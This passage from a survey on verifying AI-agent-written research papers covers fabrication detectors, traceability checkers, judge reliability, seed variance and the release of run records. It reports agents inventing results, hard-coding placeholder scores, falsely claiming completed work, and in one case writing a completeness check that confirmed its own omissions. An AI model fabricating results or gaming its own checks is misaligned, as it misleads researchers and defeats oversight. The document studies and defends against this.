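4. From the command to the code. The program should load real photographs, train the model and count its correct answers.

The table shows errors that break each link. The examples come from RECLAIM and from two studies of papers written by agents, *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) and *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026).

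| Broken link | Example | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Cell to result file | The paper gives a difference of about 10 percentage points, and the file gives 2.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Cell to result file | The paper gives a method's error as 0.045, which is really a standard deviation from another run | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
| Result file to log | The number comes from a file that the agent downloaded, and none of its own runs produced it | Salunkhe and colleagues |
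| Log to command | The paper describes 400 training epochs, and the logs show 320 | Alfaqeeh and colleagues |
| Command to code | The program draws a "success rate" at random from values around 0.85 | Chen and colleagues |

How an invented number can be detected depends on where the agent typed it. If the agent typed it into the paper, no result file contains it. If the agent typed it into a result file, no log supports it. If the agent typed it into the program, the paper, result file and log all agree, and only someone who reads the code will notice.

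### FabScore

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to check every number in a paper against its code. A coding agent does the work in four stages.

The first step is to extract the paper's claims. Each number in a table, with its row and column labels, counts as one claim. So does each figure and each result in the text that doesn't repeat a table. Settings such as the batch size don't count.

The agent then reads the code and any saved logs without running anything. This settles some claims, for example when the paper names one model and the code loads another. To confirm a figure, the agent has to find the data behind it, because a finished image is weak evidence. For claims that are still open, it runs the smallest useful part of the code. If a file is missing, the agent first tries to regenerate it with the paper's own scripts.

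Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

- Verified: the code or its output supports the claim.
- No code files: nothing in the repository relates to the claim.
- Insufficient evidence: some relevant code or output exists, but not enough to decide.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from the data in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the code runs a different procedure from the one in the paper.
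- Result fabrication: the data and procedure match, but the number doesn't.

Missing code alone never counts as fabrication. A claim with several faults gets the label for whichever comes first in the order data, experiment, result.

Chen's team applied FabScore to 6,978 claims from 144 papers. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not check 28.8%, and labelled 21.2% as fabricated. That 21.2% consisted of experiment fabrication (16.8% of all claims), result fabrication (3.0%) and data fabrication (1.4%).

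"Fabrication" here covers any conflict between the paper and the code, including honest mistakes. A wrong formula, for example, accounts for 24% of experiment fabrications. The clearest inventions are simulated or typed-in values that the agent used in place of experiments (45% of experiment fabrications) and made-up data in place of real data (65% of data fabrications). Together these come to about 590 claims, or 8% of the total. The shares are approximate because a language model sorted the claims by cause.

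One paper reported that its method improved on others by 15–30% on real datasets. Its repository had no such comparison, only a list of scores typed into the code beside a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Agents seem to hard-code placeholder scores when they can't find the data or when the experiment is too hard to build, and the placeholders then end up in the paper as findings.

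### Where the fabricated claims came from

Some of the papers came from three automated research systems, AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and *FARS* (2026). The rest were submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Data fabrication | Experiment fabrication | Result fabrication | Papers with any fabrication |
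|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 34.5% | 2.8% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 1.7% | 47.7% | 4.2% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

AI Scientist starts from fixed datasets and working code templates, which probably explains why it never made up data. MLR-Agent starts with neither and produced 72 of the 99 data fabrications. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did best because it uses newer models and several cooperating agents, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

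FabScore rated 12% of claims in the accepted conference papers as fabricated, against 54% in the rejected ones. Much of that gap exists because it couldn't check 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could check, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. A low fabrication rate can therefore mean that a paper is sound or that it came with too little code to test it.

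Six AI researchers reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers, with two people on each. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flagged using Claude Code and 270 of the 337 flagged using Codex. The team chose Claude Code because it had fewer false positives, but Codex found almost twice as many real problems in the same papers. Unless Codex simply split the papers into more claims, Claude Code missed about half of the problems, and the true fabrication rate is higher than 21.2%. Nobody searched the papers for problems that both agents had missed.

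### Real numbers in the wrong place

FabScore counts a number from the wrong run as a result fabrication, even though the agent did compute it. Alfaqeeh's team measured how common this is using the public release of *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of agent-written follow-up papers, which includes each agent's whole working folder. Lee and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had told the agents in advance that every number must trace to an entry in the logs.

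Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that uses no language model. It reads the paper's LaTeX source (the text file from which the paper is typeset) and collects every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It then searches the result files, leaving out code, notes and copies of the paper. A value in a file matches if

|value in file − value in paper| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

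where d is the number of decimal places in the paper. For percentages, it also tries the file's value multiplied by 100. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, so d is 4 and the margin is 0.00005. A result file had 0.87487, which is 0.00003 away and matches.

Matching values isn't enough, because an agent's files may contain thousands of numbers. The checker therefore compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the value in the file:

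score = shared words / (√all different words × √words in the paper's context)

If the paper's context has eight words and the file's label has four, three of which also appear in the context, there are nine different words and the score is 3 / (√9 × √8), or 0.35. To guard against chance matches, the checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751.

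The entropy's entry, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, higher than all ten alternatives, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

People labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions to find out what was wrong with the unsupported ones. They traced 158 to the right source and set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 53, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six had no source. After correcting for a sample that overrepresented certified numbers, the team estimates that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. Some agents reported a baseline's score as their own method's, or one seed's result as an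 average. In one paper, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

A simple search for the number accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, and the checker accepted seven. But the checker is so cautious that it certifies only about a third of the numbers that people could trace. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are fine, so a failed check is a reason for a person to check the number, not evidence of dishonesty.

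Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical agent did the work and then attached some results to the wrong thing. Their evidence is strong for the link between the paper and the result file, but it doesn't test how the results in that file were produced. If a program draws a success rate at random and saves it, the checker can certify that number. The judge in *Into the Unknown* also found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two sizes, but its launch script left out four of the experiments. The agent then wrote a completeness check that took its list of runs from the same script, and the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

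### One judge, asked four times

Lee's team had GPT-6 Astra judge every submission four times and used the majority verdict. The four verdicts were unanimous on 90% of the requirements, but they all came from the same model and probably share its systematic errors.

The rubrics have about 2.4 requirements per submission on whether numbers trace to the logs, but the papers that the checker could process contain an average of 147 numbers each, so the judge looks mainly at headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 14% of those requirements, but the checker certified just 14% of its numbers. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's values appear somewhere in its files, but it is unclear whether they belong where the paper puts them. In a small manual sample, some of the uncertified numbers were traceable, and others were values that the agent had worked out while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh's team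 treats it as a hypothesis that Opus 5.5 gets its headline results right and its other numbers wrong.

The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of each other agent's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker seemed equally good at finding traceable numbers whichever agent wrote them. But Astra's traceable numbers must be easier for it to find, because a checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers could not certify 76% of all the numbers in a set of papers. Clearer labels in the result files could explain part of the gap. The figure for Astra comes from only four of its 15 submissions.

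The team then had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the first judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed six. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open models) in the same order. Opus was most lenient with Anthropic's agents, but the difference could be chance. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

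### Why the write-up isn't enough

A judge that reads only the paper can't tell whether an agent ran the experiments or made up the numbers when the text would be the same either way. Better prompts, a longer rubric or a stronger model can't change this, because the difference is in the agent's files, which the judge doesn't see. The judge can catch an invented number only when the number is impossible or contradicts something else in the paper.

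The Agents4Science conference used AI reviewers, and Chen and colleagues compared the reviews with the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in 38 of the papers. The reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the claims, or 14%. Of the 49 reviews that caught a fabricated claim, 31 did so through a contradiction within the paper and two through a mismatch between the paper and the code. *FARS* also notes that current automated reviewers aren't designed to detect invented results, and it combines human reviews with an audit of each paper's files.

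*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) tested six systems that write research papers. The systems worked from descriptions of the hypotheses, methods and findings of eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers, adapted to the input each system accepts. They produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and three automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. Human experts who knew that an AI had written the papers then reviewed those ten, with three reviews planned for each. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

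One of the ten accepted papers still had placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" instead of experimental details. All the human reviewers rated it a strong reject.

The human reviewers read only the manuscripts, and MLReplicate does not validate the underlying experiments. So the 59% is the share of reviews in which an expert noticed a problem, and the true rate of invented results is unknown. The two rates can be far apart. CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes text but never runs experiments, so no run can support any new experimental result in its papers. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any system they reviewed. Its prose was more fluent than the other systems' prose, which may have made its claims easier to believe.

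Two other approaches work with limited evidence. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) includes some tasks where the best honest score is known. One dataset has so many wrong labels that accuracy should not go much above 70%, and the rubric counts a substantially higher score as fabrication unless the agent explains it. This works only if someone has established the limit in advance. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) looks for tables whose numbers fit poorly with the surrounding text. It identified AI-fabricated tables with few false alarms, but because it doesn't use code or logs, it can flag suspicious papers for a person to check but can't confirm that any particular number is real.

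People also attach real numbers to the wrong quantity. Gaddipati and colleagues argue that a system's design matters more than its computing budget, because the cheapest system did better with human reviewers than the most expensive one "despite a 38-fold difference in input tokens". By their own figures, the two systems used 8,100 and 6.8 million input tokens, a difference of about 840-fold. Their costs were $0.46 and $17.72 per paper, so 38 is probably the cost ratio. Readers can catch this mistake only because the paper reports both token counts and costs. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the cheapest system, CycleResearcher, saved money by not running any experiments.

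## Seeds, traces and files: what an outsider needs to check a reproduction

Alfaqeeh's team could trace the numbers in agent-written papers only because Lee and colleagues had published each agent's whole working folder. Developers of research agents rarely publish that much.

### What 24 research systems came with

Ding and colleagues measured how much developers publish. They searched online archives for papers about LLM agents from 2023 to June 2026, using twelve groups of search terms such as "AI scientist", and added a few older systems by hand for comparison. The search returned 144 records, or 125 without duplicates. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 35 papers and rejected 90, many of them about self-driving cars. One person coded 26 of the 35 in detail. One of the 26 was a study and another was a position paper, which left 24 systems that somebody could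 run.

| Released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How the developers chose which result to report | 16 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |

The "seeds or traces" category includes systems that released just one of the two. In the survey's full list of systems, only three released seeds, eight released traces and two released both. The survey also proposes a checklist for future papers that requires a trace to include the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. At most two of the 24 systems (8%) could meet that requirement.

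The 83% may also be too high, because nobody tested whether the released code runs. To check the classifications, a second person independently classified ten randomly chosen systems on four items. The two agreed on the released artifacts for 90% of the systems, but on how the developers selected results for only 60% and on the system's degree of autonomy for only 50%. The second person read only abstracts, which Ding's team says rarely mention code, seeds or traces. It is hard to see how that could match a full-text reading of the artifacts for nine of the ten systems, so the 90% lends little support to the 38%.

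These are research systems, not benchmark entries. One writes peer reviews, and another is a materials laboratory platform from 2020. The figures therefore don't mean that outsiders can check 38% of reproductions. A benchmark's organisers can demand a record from every entrant, as Hugging Face did for its ICML challenge. We can infer only that developers usually publish the program and usually don't publish a record of its runs. If such a system reports that it has reproduced a paper, an outsider can often run the system but not see the run behind the report.

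### Whose record is missing

Three parties produce records that matter for checking a reproduction, and a gap in each one rules out a different check.

| Whose record | What it contains | What an outsider can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors | seeds, data split, results for each seed, trained weights | whether a number that misses the target is within the original experiment's normal variation |
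| The agent | commands, logs, final code, saved outputs | whether a program computed the number, and how many attempts the agent made |
| The grader | rubric, prompts, model version, verdict on each requirement | whether the same evidence would get the same grade again |

The agent's record can't supply information missing from the authors' record. RECLAIM's logs show that the agents ran the right experiment in all 76 near misses, but they don't show why the results differed.

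Without a record of the agent's run, an outsider can't tell whether it copied an answer or how many attempts it made. If an agent ran twelve star-cloud analyses and kept only the one that matched the paper, its files would be consistent, and nobody could tell that it had discarded the other eleven.

The grader's record of verdicts gets the least attention. A reader of the ICML challenge could find 405 claims with contradictory verdicts only because Hugging Face had published the verdict on every claim, not just total points. The same applies to scores that companies publish for their own models. Qwen's table names the judge that gave Qwen3.8-Max 93.0%, which many tables don't do, but an outsider would also need the submissions and the verdict on each leaf to check the figure.

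### How far apart two honest runs can be

Suppose an experiment's accuracy is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. If the paper and the reproduction each report one run of the same correct code, a tolerance of 1 point would fail the reproduction 48% of the time, and a tolerance of 2 points would fail it 16% of the time.

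The odds depend on what each side reports:

| The paper reports | The reproducer reports | Gap over 1 point | Gap over 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | one run | 48% | 16% |
| mean of five seeds | one run | 36% | 7% |
| mean of five seeds | mean of five seeds | 11% | 0.2% |
| best of five seeds | one run | 59% | 25% |

The last row is the most troublesome because the error goes mostly in one direction. The best of five results lies on average 1.16 points above the mean. A correct rerun with a new seed will fall short of that best result five times out of six, whatever the shape of the distribution, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. The rerun will fall more than a point short 55% of the time, compared with 24% if the paper had reported a single run.

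Publishing the winning seed only partly solves this. Anyone with the same code and a similar machine could then get the reported number, which shows that the authors didn't invent it. But that number would still be the best of five, and a reader needs the other four results to see that.

In practice, the standard deviation across seeds can be far from 1 point. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 50 copies of an image classifier, trained with different seeds, had a standard deviation of 0.1% in accuracy. The paper itself measures certified robustness, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the classification. With ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. A 1-point tolerance would be ten standard deviations wide for accuracy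 but almost useless for certified robustness, so a benchmark can't apply one tolerance to every paper.

Other recent measurements fall between these extremes:

- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers retrained a language model with the same recipe and different seeds. Its score on a 1,000-question test moved about twice as much as the 3.4 points that the choice of questions would explain.
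- In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), retraining object detectors with two more seeds gave a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the mean score. All the paper's tests of individual components nevertheless come from single runs, which it openly discloses.
- *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a control experiment, in which researchers switch off randomly chosen parts of a language model, with eight more seeds. For one model, the original value of 36% turned out to be the highest of the nine, and the other eight averaged 8%. For another model, the original value was the median.

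An agent that reran that control once would probably get something near 8% and fail, even if it did everything right. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) finds that changing only the seed can reverse the ranking of language models in published comparisons. The papers it re-examined claimed advantages of 0.008 to 0.017 without reporting the effect of the seed.

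Missing seeds matter less when the target is a conclusion instead of a number, which fits the success Gundersen and colleagues had in reproducing papers that left seeds out. In the team's statistical model, a missing seed counted strongly in favour of success. This is probably because the team could notice a missing seed only in shared code, and most papers with shared code reproduced. However, the team got output identical to the original in at least one experiment for only four of the 22 papers.

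### Why an agent's run can't be repeated exactly

Fixing the seed in an experiment's code makes that experiment more or less repeatable, but the agent that wrote the code may write it differently on another run, because the agent makes its own random choices.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of a combination's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

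The scores varied just as much at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token and every run should in theory be the same. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to rounding, differences between processors and the way servers handle many requests at once, all of which can slightly change the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change is enough to alter which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

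In one example, two runs at temperature 0 had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Their outputs were identical for 93 tokens, and then one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched a single file put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other found the right place and passed.

Scores can vary much more between runs on a single task than on a whole benchmark. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. One model that Bjarnason's team tested completed about 34% of the bug fixes in a typical run, but completed only 15.5% of them in every one of five attempts. An outsider who reruns an agent and sees it fail therefore learns little about whether the first success was genuine.

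Even with perfect records, outsiders may be unable to run the same agent or auditor in a few years if it depends on a hosted model. Salunkhe and colleagues reached one of their four agents, Muse Spark 1.2, through Meta's online service, and Meta can update or withdraw the model at any time. Their auditor is hosted too.

The only way to measure an agent's typical performance is to run it repeatedly. Bjarnason's team calculates how many runs of each agent are needed to detect a real difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures fit a standard formula:

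runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference.

Reproduction benchmarks need more runs because they have fewer tasks. If their tasks are as unpredictable as SWE-bench's, a 100-paper benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √(500/100), or 3.4 points. RECLAIM's top two agents were 4 points apart after one run each, so their order could easily be chance. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 11 runs of each agent. This estimate is rough, and strong agents may vary less. When Nadgir and colleagues repeated five agents' runs on CORE-Bench, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

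### Grading the same record again

An outsider can check one reproduction without rerunning the agent. The final code, software versions and seeds are enough to rerun the experiment, as PaperBench does on a fresh machine. To check the grade, they need the evidence the grader saw.

A published record lets people investigate questions that the benchmark's builders didn't think of. Nadgir's team found CORE-Bench's faulty tasks and shortcuts by reading logs, and Alfaqeeh's team wrote a new checker long after the agents had finished. If a better judge appears later, anyone can apply it to old attempts without rerunning the experiments. A language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same record, but an outsider can run it ten times and see how much they vary.

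The benchmarks with the fullest releases differ in what they leave for an outsider:

| Benchmark | Published record of the agents' work | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | logs, with the code and data behind the analysis | a program that compares answers |
| RECLAIM | run logs | one named model with a rubric fixed in advance; people regraded 396 runs |
| ICML 2026 challenge | commands, scripts and outputs of the runs that entrants chose to log | one named model, with a public verdict on each claim |
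| *Into the Unknown* | each agent's whole working folder | one named model, asked four times |

CORE-Bench has the easiest grade to check, since comparing two numbers needs no judge. RECLAIM is the most useful for studying a judge, because its human grades show where people disagreed with it. The ICML challenge has by far the most attempts, but its records are selective.

### Auditing a repository without running it

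Records are no help for the thousands of papers whose authors never kept them. An easier approach is to inspect a paper's released code and predict whether anyone could reproduce the results from it.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this. It collects 7,553 problems that users reported on the GitHub pages of 1,149 machine learning papers, such as missing data files or settings that contradict the paper. An agent reads the paper and a copy of the code from before any fix, without running anything or going online, and lists the problems that users are likely to hit. A language model then compares the agent's first ten predictions with the users' reports, which the agent never sees.

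The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, predicted exactly the same problem that a user reported for 60% of the papers from a 2026 conference, and a related one for 90%. The 60% is more useful because a "related" problem can be a different missing file of the same kind, and with ten guesses a generic complaint about missing files will often count as related. The agent exactly matched only 25% of the individual reports. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents may be partly due to bias towards its own answers.

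Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of at most 3.5%, which is how often an agent shown repaired code still reported the problem that the code's owners had fixed. This rate doesn't show how many of an agent's other reports are wrong. The team also examined 89 cases in which the agent's top prediction matched no user report, and found plausible evidence for the problem in all 89. Users often report only the first problem that stops them, so real problems can go unreported. But every paper in the study had at least one reported problem, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about a sound repository.

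An audit like this costs an average of $1.26 per paper with the best agent, compared with SAI's median of about $8,900 for a full reproduction. The agents were good at spotting wrong set-ups and immediate crashes, but worse at spotting the errors that matter most for reproduction, where code runs to the end and gives the wrong number.

*ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 fixed checks and no language model. Its program awards up to 100 points for signs that other people could rerun the code, such as pinned library versions and a link to the data. Seeds are worth 3 points, and the program deducts another 10 if too few of the files that use random numbers set a seed.

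They applied it to 423 repositories of notebooks from biomedical papers, for which an earlier project had recorded whether the code ran. A repository whose code ran had a 54% chance of scoring higher than one whose code failed, compared with 50% if the scores were random. One repository with pinned versions, a link to its data and a well-organised README scored 54 but failed to install because two libraries conflicted. Another specified almost nothing and scored 14, but its code ran.

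The score was better at distinguishing the causes of failure. Repositories that failed during installation had the most detailed software specifications, presumably because only a stated version can conflict with another. A low mark for specifications suggested a missing library or data file instead. The score could therefore help an archive's staff decide what to ask an author for, as Samuel and colleagues intend. The results offer little evidence about seeds, because "success" here means that the code ran without errors, and nobody compared its output with the papers.

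A seed check can also pass code that isn't repeatable. The code for *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) sets seeds for all four of its random number generators, so it would presumably pass. But it leaves on a GPU setting that makes runs faster but less repeatable, and the paper warns that two runs may differ. A reader who relied on the seeds alone could mistake that difference for a failed reproduction.

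### Recording a run as it happens

An experiment tracker, such as the Trackio tool in the ICML challenge, avoids some of this guesswork by recording each run's settings, code version, software and results, so an outsider can repeat the run. Somebody still has to check that the paper describes the run correctly, as Alfaqeeh's team did.

A provenance graph also records how runs and files depend on each other, for example that one program cleaned a dataset, another trained a model on the cleaned data and a third scored the model. Ding and colleagues describe a method from 2014 that compares the graphs of two runs and finds where they first diverge. Suppose a reproducer gets 0.88 instead of 0.91. If both graphs contain the same cleaned dataset but different trained models, the difference arose in training. If the cleaned datasets differ, there is no reason to look at the training code yet. The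 near misses in RECLAIM need this kind of diagnosis, but it works only if the original researchers kept a graph too.

Newer versions also record a model's prompts and responses, so a reader can trace an agent's mistake from step to step. They still miss anything the agent does outside the recording software, and the agent's written reason for a step may differ from what led to it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the tools are mature but that agents seldom use them in a way that exposes enough for an outsider to check. The remedy is to run every command through a recorder that the agent can't bypass or edit.

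### A research package for agents

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose a more radical change, which is to replace the paper as the main record of research. Their Agent-Native Research Artifact is a folder with four parts:

- the claims, each linked to the experiment that tests it;
- the code, with every setting explained and the seeds and software versions listed;
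- a history of the project as a branching tree, including the experiments that failed;
- the evidence, meaning the exact results and logs.

A full history would include the four unreported seeds. Keeping the evidence in its own folder lets a benchmark give an agent everything except the answers, so the agent has no published number to copy.

The proposal is based on how much papers leave out. Liu and colleagues compared 8,921 requirements from PaperBench's rubrics with the papers themselves and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them, and 37.3% of those about writing code. The papers often omitted settings.

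The team then tested whether agents do better with these packages than with a paper and its code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about 30 projects, and a stronger Claude model graded the answers. Accuracy was 72.4% with the paper and code and 93.7% with the packages. In a second test, agents attempted 150 reproduction tasks from 15 PaperBench papers. Their success rate, weighted towards harder tasks, was 57.4% with the paper and code and 64.4% with the packages. Agents did better with the package on eight papers, equally well on five and worse on two.

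These results overstate what the new format achieves, because the two agents didn't have the same information. The team built each PaperBench package from the paper, its code and PaperBench's expert rubric, which contains settings that the paper omits. The comparison agent got only the paper and the code. In the reproduction test, the judge also graded against requirements from the rubrics, so the agent with the package had notes based partly on the grading criteria. The comparison is fairer on questions that the PaperBench papers themselves answer, where the gain was much smaller, from 89.8% to 96.7% accuracy.

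The test also left out the most promising safeguard, which is withholding the evidence folder from the agent. Agents with packages received the folder, although the team masked the expected results in the task instructions. Agents made up results in one run with a package and two without. Three cases are too few to show that the format reduces fabrication, and none of them tests what happens when the agent can't see the answers.

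Failure records had mixed effects when agents tried to improve on earlier solutions instead of reproducing them. On all five research engineering tasks, the agent with the records made useful progress sooner than the agent without them. In one case it took nine minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours. It finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of those two, it kept to an approach recommended in the records while the other agent found a better one. This drawback probably matters less for checking papers, because a reproducer has less need to invent a new approach.

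Most researchers won't fill in such a folder by hand, so the team's program reads a researcher's conversations with a coding agent after each session and files the decisions, results and dead ends. That could work for research done with agents. For older papers, a program has to rebuild the folder from published material, and it can't recover seeds or failed experiments that nobody wrote down.

### What publishing the record costs

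A more complete published record is also more useful for cheating. Complete traces of successful attempts are worse than the leftover files behind CORE-Bench's shortcuts, because they contain a worked solution to every task and a future model may learn them in training. Liu and colleagues list as an advantage that each of their packages can serve as a training environment, with the task in one folder and the reward in another, but training on a package would contaminate any test that uses the same paper.

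Benchmark builders could reduce the damage by publishing a hash of each record immediately and releasing the record itself only when they retire the task. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This approach suits a benchmark like RECLAIM, which is designed to be rebuilt every year from new papers. But outsiders would have to wait a year to check a score, and by then few people may care about it. Giving a few independent auditors early access would help, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

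Privacy is harder to protect in a trace than in a paper. A log of commands can expose passwords, user names and login keys for online services. If the trace includes a researcher's conversations with an agent, it may also contain unpublished ideas and remarks about colleagues. Li and colleagues used only public reports, but they still advise leaving out the names of the people who wrote them. In medicine and social science, even the saved outputs may contain personal data, so an outside checker may need to work on the data holder's machines.

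Text is fairly easy to store. Bjarnason's 60,000 attempts used 25.6 billion tokens, or roughly 100 GB at about four characters per token, which is less than many laptops hold. Trained models take up more space. For a single experiment, five copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one for each seed, need about 70 GB at two bytes per parameter. Saved predictions are much smaller and are often enough to recompute a score.
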